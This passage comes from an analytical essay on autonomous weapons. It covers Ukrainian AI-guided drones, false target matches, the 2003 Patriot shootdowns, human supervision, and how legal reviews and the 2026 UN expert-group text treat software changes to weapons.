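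CSIS lists the most common causes of failed target recognition in Ukraine. Both sides use inflatable tanks, false artillery and camouflage. Jamming interrupts the data that drones and operators exchange. Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary cameras and infrared sensors, and dense towns confuse even sophisticated sensors and trained operators. According to CSIS, recognition works well in controlled conditions but becomes less precise in real fighting. These observations come from soldiers and manufacturers, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

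Even a modest loss of accuracy can greatly increase the share of matches that are wrong. In the earlier example with four launchers and forty lorries, about one match in six was a lorry. Suppose rain lowers the share of launchers that the munition matches from 95 to 80 per cent, and raises the share of lorries from 2 to 6 per cent. More than two matches in five would then be lorries. Staff who expected the rain could require a closer match, though the munition would then miss more launchers. If the rain started after take-off, only an operator or a rule triggered by poor visibility could help.

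### Ukraine's homing drones

Ukraine has the most experience with weapons that continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. Most of its small attack drones are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming cuts the link to the pilot, often in the last part of the flight, so manufacturers add software that locks on to the target's image and steers the drone the rest of the way.

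Autonomous navigation software, which covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres, makes a drone much more likely to hit its target. According to the CSIS report quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, it raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The size of the gain depends on the starting point, however. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that pilots flying by hand were hitting 30 to 50 per cent of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Compared with that rate, the new drones would hit roughly twice as often, rather than four or five times as often. The figures seem to be estimates from people who use or make the drones, and crews may have saved the better drones for particular kinds of target.

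Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones has grown quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) put them at about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's purchases, and reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that the technology spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and in 2026 reached intermediate-range drones, which since the spring have been hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

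Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons as defined here, because a pilot first chooses the particular vehicle to attack. Russia's Tyuvik is similar. Its developers say that it strikes on its own after operators have determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's 2025 analysis *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The Ukrainian evidence is therefore mostly about finishing an attack and less about choosing what to attack.

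Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian software can identify enemy vehicles by itself and that some of it can single out soldiers. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Still, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in September, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

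The period in which nobody can intervene is also short when a pilot has already chosen the target. The Ukrainian Hornet can strike at 200 kilometres an hour, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, and so covers the last kilometre in 18 seconds and the last 100 metres in under two. A bomb dropped from a few kilometres up leaves a similar period without intervention. For the munition that searches farmland for an hour, that period is up to 200 times as long, so accepting the Hornet does not require accepting the munition.

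Better links may shorten the gap further. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russian developers began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones at scale around the start of 2026, which let pilots fly them from farther away. Developers are therefore improving remote control as well as autonomy. However, the company that runs the satellites can cut off a user.

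### A hit does not mean that the attack was right

These hit rates measure whether a drone reaches the object its pilot chose, not whether that object was a lawful target or whether somebody should have called off the attack. A strike on an inflatable tank or a bus counts as a hit if the pilot aimed at it.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex recalls hitting "what appeared to be" a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and says the strike would have been impossible without the AI guidance. The software guided the drone to the vehicle, but any doubt about whether it was a tank already existed when the pilot selected it. Software that only follows an image would have followed the wrong vehicle just as well.

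The same improvement can also take away a chance to adapt. A hand-flown drone that loses its link usually misses its target. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* reports that jamming has caused thousands of drones to crash early. A drone with homing software continues without the link, so if a family walks up to the target vehicle during the last ten seconds, the pilot can no longer steer the drone away. But a drone that crashes early near a village could hit a house. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

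Casualty counts alone do not show how well adjustment works, because an investigator who finds the remains of a drone in a garden may have no way to tell whether a pilot or the software controlled its final seconds, or what either was aiming at. Kryzhanivska cites an analyst, Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Luzghin argues that Russia is using cities to calibrate camera guidance and is judging the results from videos that residents post. This is plausible because daylight suits cameras, but the timing alone does not prove the motive. Adjustable weapons protect civilians only if the people adjusting them intend that, and if Luzghin is right, Russia is adapting its weapons quickly by testing them in ways that harm civilians.

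### Rules for aborting, and learning in flight

A preset rule is the fastest way to stop an attack. It is also the only way that works without a communications link, unless the weapon can learn or reason for itself. The rule can be simple. The Harpy, for example, breaks off its attack if the target radar stops transmitting. A rule about civilians is harder, because the munition has to recognise them. The ZIR module can already label civilian cars, minivans and lorries as well as tanks, so a manufacturer could in principle build such a rule around it. How well the rule would work depends on how often the module mislabels vehicles.

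False detections are a practical obstacle. CSIS notes that real-time recognition means analysing 30 or more video frames a second. At 30 frames a second, the software checks 300 frames during a ten-second approach. If it wrongly detected a person in one frame in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly abort about a quarter of its attacks. Designers can reduce this by requiring the software to detect a person in ten frames in a row before aborting. That takes a third of a second, in which a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers less than 20 metres. But this helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a shadow that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

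An army under pressure may respond to false alarms by making the rule less sensitive, so that it misses more people who are actually there. The munition also needs room to divert safely. If it aborts 500 metres from the target, it has about nine seconds to climb away or come down in an empty field, but if it aborts at 50 metres, it may hit something whatever it does.

Boulanin and colleagues make the more basic objection that even a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag would lack a person's ability to adapt to the circumstances. This objection applies to rules that list particular signs, but less so to a broad rule to hold fire near any person.

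Learning during the mission has the least evidence behind it. The CSIS report says that machine learning lets systems learn from each operation and refine their responses, but also that Ukrainian forces had so far used AI on drones only for basic recognition and tracking. Software can improve from one operation to the next without learning during the mission, because engineers can retrain it on the ground and install an ordinary update.

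It is also unclear what a single-use munition could usefully learn in an hour. If it had mistaken a lorry for a target, it would need a person to correct it or a closer look to reveal the error before it struck. Several munitions could share what they detected, but they could share mistakes just as easily, and an enemy might try to mislead them. Software that updates its stored image of a vehicle as the vehicle turns a corner is more modest and more useful. It helps the munition follow the vehicle but does not help it decide whether to attack.

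### Old claims about what software cannot do

Some of the best-known doubts about these weapons are based on what computers could do years ago. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. By 2026 Ukrainian drones were attacking convoys, and the ZIR module is designed to hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour.

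Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that software outperformed people at recognising objects only in narrow circumstances, and struggled with intent and context. As a general statement about AI, this is out of date. Their example was a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank while people nearby laughed. An expert had written in 2012 that computers were very far from understanding why it was funny. The strongest AI models of 2026 can explain a scene like that, and can discuss whether people standing around a lorry look like soldiers or like villagers collecting food.

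Small munitions have far less computing power than the data centres that run the strongest models. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, even at half a byte per parameter. According to Kryzhanivska, the Russian systems run on cheap single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4, or Chinese equivalents that cost about $100. A Raspberry Pi 4 has at most 8 gigabytes of memory. It can recognise shapes, but it cannot run anything like the models that explain photographs.

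The munition could send its pictures to a model in a data centre, but that requires a link, and with a link a person could look at them too. The model would still be useful, because it could monitor a hundred feeds continuously and alert an operator when one shows lorries. Larger drones can carry better computers, and small models keep improving, so the gap between onboard and data-centre models will probably narrow. Staff can also use the strongest models before launch to check things such as which roads fill up on market days. Used that way, the model is decision-support software that helps the commander choose better settings.

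Some limits do not depend on the quality of the software. A munition with no communications link cannot receive word that the enemy has agreed to a ceasefire, that police have diverted traffic or that another weapon has just destroyed the rest of the battery, and neither can a human pilot with no radio.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, although commanders changed their orders after the first.

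*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account of the Patriot missile system by a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with it for more than 35 years. The logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where air traffic is denser and harder to identify. The army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after firing at Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against this reliance in a 1992 paper.

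Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew fired in what they took to be self-defence and killed both airmen. Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes:

- The criteria for recognising these missiles covered types from all over the world and were far too broad for Iraq.
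- The Tornado's identification equipment did not answer the battery's signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.
- Its crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

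People could have adapted the weapon before and during the engagement. McCarthy, in a master's thesis at MIT, notes that the crew could have manually entered narrower criteria, but that their headquarters never told them to. They also had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American inquiry found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

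Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which was meant to guarantee a second check. Two days after the Tornado's loss, according to SpaceNews, a battery locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery, believing that it belonged to the enemy.

On 2 April a battery shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, and a launcher fired at once. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for the missile, detected the Hornet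 instead.

The official summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's account. According to the summary, operators at two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Adding a human step did not prevent the shootdown in either account. In Hawley's, the new safeguard failed because the person who lifted it misunderstood what would happen, while in the official summary several people took a second look and all made the same mistake.

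| Shootdown | What people could have changed | Orders afterwards | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 22 March | Narrower criteria, or waiting before firing | Launchers on standby until somebody readies them | A Patriot shot down the Hornet |
| Hornet, 2 April | The operating mode, the order to ready, or aborting the missile in flight | No firing without specific Air Force permission, even in self-defence | No more Patriot launches in the campaign |

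The last order is not evidence that closer supervision works. Hawley says it more or less took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. Luckily, no more missiles came. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* also mentions an order barring crews from using fully automatic modes. If Hawley is right about the Hornet, that order either came later or did not reach those batteries.

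The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending and destroyed at least eight. Friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but they were also two of Patriot's eleven engagements. Rare mistakes made up a large share of the engagements because nearly everything in view was harmless, as with the munition over a busy road.

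The board blamed poor identification equipment, weak communications and the system's largely automatic operation. It recommended giving operators more control, but this would help only if they also had better information than the crews had in 2003.

### How well people supervise

Hawley doubts that people can do what such recommendations ask of them. He draws on decades of research on automation, which found that people who only monitor a machine are slower to notice problems and take longer to respond. Long periods without trouble make them complacent, and they lose skills they seldom practise. An American general summed up the Patriot crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that a supervised weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

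This is one specialist's reading of the research, but his record gives it weight. An officer who had investigated the shootdowns told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Patriot crews are an imperfect comparison for operators of loitering munitions, because the crews watch symbols on a radar screen for days. An operator who watches one munition's video for an hour has an easier task and can recognise a lorry by sight. Giving the same operator ten munitions would remove much of that advantage.

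People can also be slow to stop an attack when they control every shot. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Navy fighters in the Red Sea. One hit a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed within one or two aircraft lengths of the second jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and word spread that the ship might be firing at friendly aircraft, but the officer on watch gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. Identification equipment and data links had been failing for weeks, and the crew wrongly believed they were working. An autonomous mode did not cause this, so removing automation would not solve the problem.

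Some newer weapons leave the operator very little to do. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine's latest interceptor automates 95 per cent of the process of shooting down a Shahed drone and needs one click from a person. One click may be enough when the target is an uncrewed drone in skies closed to civilian flights. It would not be enough over farmland unless the operator had time to check any nearby road first and was used to refusing strikes.

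Hawley thinks armies can improve supervision by teaching crews when the system tends to be wrong, training them on hard cases and keeping them in the job long enough to become experts. After 2003 the American army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and crews still moved on before they became proficient. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. An army that wants to know whether its operators would spare the lorry drivers should therefore include lorries in a trial without warning the operators.

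## Who may change the software, and when it must be reviewed again

Suppose a trial shows that a munition mistakes civilian lorries for launchers. Engineers could retrain its software, but the weapon would then differ from the one that lawyers reviewed and the army tested. If they leave the software unchanged, the munition will keep making a known mistake.

Software that changed itself in flight might correct the mistake sooner, and a weapon that cannot change may fail to suit new circumstances. But the commander who approved the launch judged how the original version of the munition would behave, so the legal assessment may no longer apply to the changed version that carries out the strike.

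An army can avoid much of this dilemma by having people change the software between missions and check it before the next launch. It then has to decide who may approve changes and which ones need a new check.

### What a weapons review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this weapons review itself, by whatever method it chooses, and need not publish the result.

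Reviewers traditionally ask whether a weapon is banned by treaty, causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature. They consider its normal or expected use and leave the commander to judge whether each attack is lawful.

It is hard to decide when a software update makes a weapon "new". A rifle may stay much the same for decades after its review, but engineers may update a munition's software every few weeks. The ICRC considers a new review necessary if a modification affects the weapon's function or effects. Retraining a munition to tell lorries from launchers clearly meets that test.

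An autonomous weapon carries out tasks that the law of targeting regulates and that soldiers would otherwise perform. In *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapons law, argues that reviewers should therefore also examine whether the weapon can perform those tasks lawfully in the conditions where the army means to use it. For the munition in the lorry case, the tasks would include recognising a launcher and staying inside the search area.

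This approach helps to decide which updates need review. If engineers change how the munition recognises launchers, reviewers should examine that function again. Even a better battery could require a review if it let the munition search for three hours when reviewers had assumed one. But functions in trained software are hard to separate. Retraining a model to reject lorries may also change how it classifies buses, so reviewers cannot safely check only the function that engineers meant to change.

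### The clause on weapons that change themselves

Under the December 2025 draft from the UN expert group (the GGE on LAWS), states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". This covers changes that the weapon makes by learning in real time. States should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Under a separate clause on changes that people make, states should review any modification with a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects.

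The clause on mission parameters leaves a good deal open. At an online consultation in January, some participants objected to the word "significantly" (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). They had reason to, because a change that an engineer might call small could triple the danger to lorry drivers. In the earlier example with four launchers and forty lorries, the software matched 2 per cent of lorries, so about one match in six was a lorry. If a change to the software raised that rate to 6 per cent, nearly two matches in five would be lorries.

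The draft also does not define "mission parameters". The phrase plainly covers the search area and the time limit, but it is less clear whether it covers the features the software uses to recognise a launcher. A munition that learned to recognise launchers by different features could keep the parameter "launchers only" while striking different vehicles. The clause on modifications might apply, but nobody could review the change before the strike.

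"Human intervention" could also require very little. An operator who pressed "accept" when the munition proposed a new target description would arguably have intervened, even without understanding the change.

### From the December draft to the September text

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, issued revised drafts in June and July 2026. The June draft kept the December requirement that a human assess legal obligations. The July draft dropped the restriction on targets, which the December draft had worded as "military objects", a vaguer term than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature".

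The limit on engagements was also gone by the group's final session, held from 31 August to 4 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from that session, the ICRC asked states to restore both limits. It argued that the remaining measures, such as those on area and duration, were already a minimum. They set no maximum area or duration, and some required only that users "can" do certain things. Canada replied that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations.

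Delegates also argued about whether control has to continue after activation. Under one proposed phrase, people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible when air defences have only seconds to react. Israel said people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but said people must control its effects in each attack.

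Singapore's objection is convincing for a gun that shoots down missiles but weaker for a munition that searches for an hour, since an operator with a link to it has plenty of time to act. A clause that required such a capacity only where feasible would have met most of the objection.

In another debate that week, which the United Nations also transcribed, Singapore said that staff can choose mission parameters but can never determine the exact circumstances of a strike, because the weather may change or the enemy may do something unexpected. Singapore was arguing about the definition of these weapons, but its point applies to every limit set in advance and is also a reason to want some means of adapting after launch.

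The group adopted its report on 4 September. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described it as an agreement among all 128 states that belong to the convention. Sari quotes the definition in paragraph 25 in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

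The table compares the December clauses with what delegates reported during the final week.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final session, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by the weapon itself | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Mission parameters are in paragraph 36D, which Türkiye reads as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised |
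| Duration and area | States should limit both | The ICRC describes limits without fixed thresholds |
| Number of engagements | States should limit it | Absent from the text under debate, and the ICRC asks for its return |
| Types of target | Military objects only | No such restriction in the text under debate, and the ICRC asks for military objectives by nature |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | Paragraph 37 uses "must", according to Türkiye |

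A few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye explained how it interpreted the text, according to a United Nations transcript. The change from "should" to "must" addresses one complaint from January, when participants objected that the draft only recommended reviews, testing and training. In March, Stop Killer Robots had also asked for wording that could become binding (*Box IV*, 2026).

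But Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that the word "must" only reflects obligations that each state already has. On that reading, paragraph 37 creates no new review obligations for states outside the Protocol. Türkiye also said that the report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Both statements are one government's interpretation, but they show that there may be little agreement behind the stronger verb.

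Austria complained at a later meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparations for that conference). Supporters of a treaty still thought the result usable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the group's progress.

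### What the new definition does to reviews

Earlier drafts covered "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts that the weapon needs to work. The new phrase, "operating together", may cover a looser network in which one sensor finds a vehicle, a computer elsewhere checks it and the nearest weapon attacks. The parts can change from one strike to the next. Sari suggests that states might therefore have to review sensors and software that are not themselves weapons. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing.

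If Sari is right, an army could modify the munition by changing a different system. Suppose a surveillance drone directs the munition to the areas it searches, and engineers update the drone's software so that it reports more lorries as possible launchers. The munition will then encounter more lorries, even though its own code is unchanged. A review that covered only the munition would miss this change.

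The definition excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined a specific target or a specific group of targets. Norway gave the example of a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. The exclusion is sensible in principle, but a convoy can change. If civilian lorries join it after launch, software that treats every vehicle in the convoy as part of the target group may strike them. The definition would not cover that attack, but the general duties in Article 57 would still apply.

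### Two more years without agreed legal force

The Review Conference, which ended on 21 November, did not decide whether any new rules would be legally binding. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward".

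For at least the next two years, the rules on changing a weapon's software will come from national policy and, for states bound by it, Article 36. The clause on self-modifying weapons is not legally binding, but a state could already adopt it in its own instructions.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed public example of national policy. Sari cites the version of 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, shows in an annotated copy that the directive applies from design and testing through to use and covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

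The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Neither the directive nor the UN draft sets a limit in minutes or kilometres, but the directive is more concrete because it prescribes what the weapon must do when it cannot stay within the intended limits.

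This rule would not have saved the lorry drivers, because it applies only when a weapon detects that it has exceeded its limits. If a munition mistakes a lorry for a launcher within its permitted area and hour, the software registers a correct match, so the munition does not stop or ask for instructions.

If the weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the US military must test it again to check that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features. Senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much from the approved ones that the approval no longer fits. The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review when there is an urgent military need.

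Retesting after every such change would make learning in flight very difficult, since nobody can run a test programme between two strikes. The directive has nearly the same effect as the December clause, but achieves it differently. It is easier to apply, because engineers can tell whether the software has changed more easily than lawyers can agree on whether a change is significant. But the directive is a policy that the department can rewrite, and the waiver is most likely to matter in a war, when engineers are also making the most changes.

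### Lorries matched as launchers

In the earlier example, tests before deployment found that the munition's software classified 95 per cent of launchers and 2 per cent of civilian lorries as launchers. Farmers have since hung nets over their lorries to protect them from drones. When a sergeant in the unit runs footage of 30 lorries through the software, it classifies six of them as launchers.

Six in 30 is a false-match rate of 20 per cent. At that rate, in an area with four launchers and forty such lorries, about two matches in three would be lorries. The sample is small, but the result is enough to act on, because even if the true rate were half as high, about half the matches would be wrong.

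The unit should first stop launching the munition wherever it might meet these lorries, unless an operator approves each strike. A commander who knows about the error can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, and the ICRC would call such an attack indiscriminate. The unit should also recall any munition already searching near a road, if it can. The duty to cancel may not strictly apply yet, because it has not become apparent that a particular target is unlawful, but the duties to verify targets and take constant care are reason enough for the recall.

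The unit also has to report the error to other units and its headquarters, because every munition with the same software probably has the same error, and other commanders cannot allow for it unless they know about it.

Who may fix the munition depends on the kind of change. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Change | Who may make it | How quickly | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|---|
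| Switching off the launcher profile | The unit | Minutes | No |
| Requiring a closer match, within the tested range | The commander | Minutes | No |
| Moving the search away from roads | The commander | Minutes | No |
| Retraining the software on lorries with nets | Engineers, with testers and a lawyer | One to several weeks | Yes |
| Letting the munition relearn in flight | Nobody, under the December clause, if the change is significant | Before the strike, in principle | Impossible in time |

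The first three changes are uses of an already approved weapon, provided the reviewers considered those settings. They are also fairly safe to leave to the unit because they narrow what the munition can attack. Any vehicle that passes a stricter test would also have passed the looser one. However, a stricter setting may cause the munition to pass over a launcher it would otherwise have struck, keep searching and then hit a lorry.

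A stricter setting may not be enough either. Suppose the software then matches only 70 per cent of launchers and 4 per cent of lorries. More than a third of the matches would still be lorries. If the commander could also confine the search to fields with the same four launchers but only two lorries, fewer than 3 in 100 matches would be lorries. Moving the search helps more than adjusting the software, and the commander can do it at once.

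Retraining can add mistakes as well as remove them. The new model might stop accepting netted lorries as targets but start accepting netted hay trailers. A technician in the unit may well have the skill to retrain the model overnight, but should not be able to load the result into an armed munition alone. In some armies nobody could retrain it, because the manufacturer keeps the source code and the training data. An army that wants quick corrections has to secure access to both when it buys the weapon.

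The testing is hard to shorten. If the new software mistakes none of 150 netted lorries for launchers, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate on such lorries is below 2 per cent. They need 150 different lorries, because 150 frames of one lorry provide little more information than a single frame. They also need separate footage of another 150 for training. If drones film 40 suitable lorries a day, collecting all 300 takes just over a week. The testers must then check that the software still recognises launchers and is no more likely than before to mistake buses and tractors for them.

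Lawyers could keep the legal review of an update short by approving in advance the tests it must pass, then checking the update against them. A new kind of target or a move from farmland to a city would still need a full review. If every review takes three months, an army will be tempted to call its updates minor, so a quick procedure may protect civilians better than a thorough one that engineers avoid.

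The launchers might keep firing at the town while the commander waits for the correction. The commander can use a drone whose pilot chooses each target, or the same munition with an operator who approves each strike. If neither is available, the uncorrected munition may still be lawful over fields that lorries cannot reach. Urgency does not permit an indiscriminate attack, so a late correction does not entitle the commander to send the uncorrected munition over the road.
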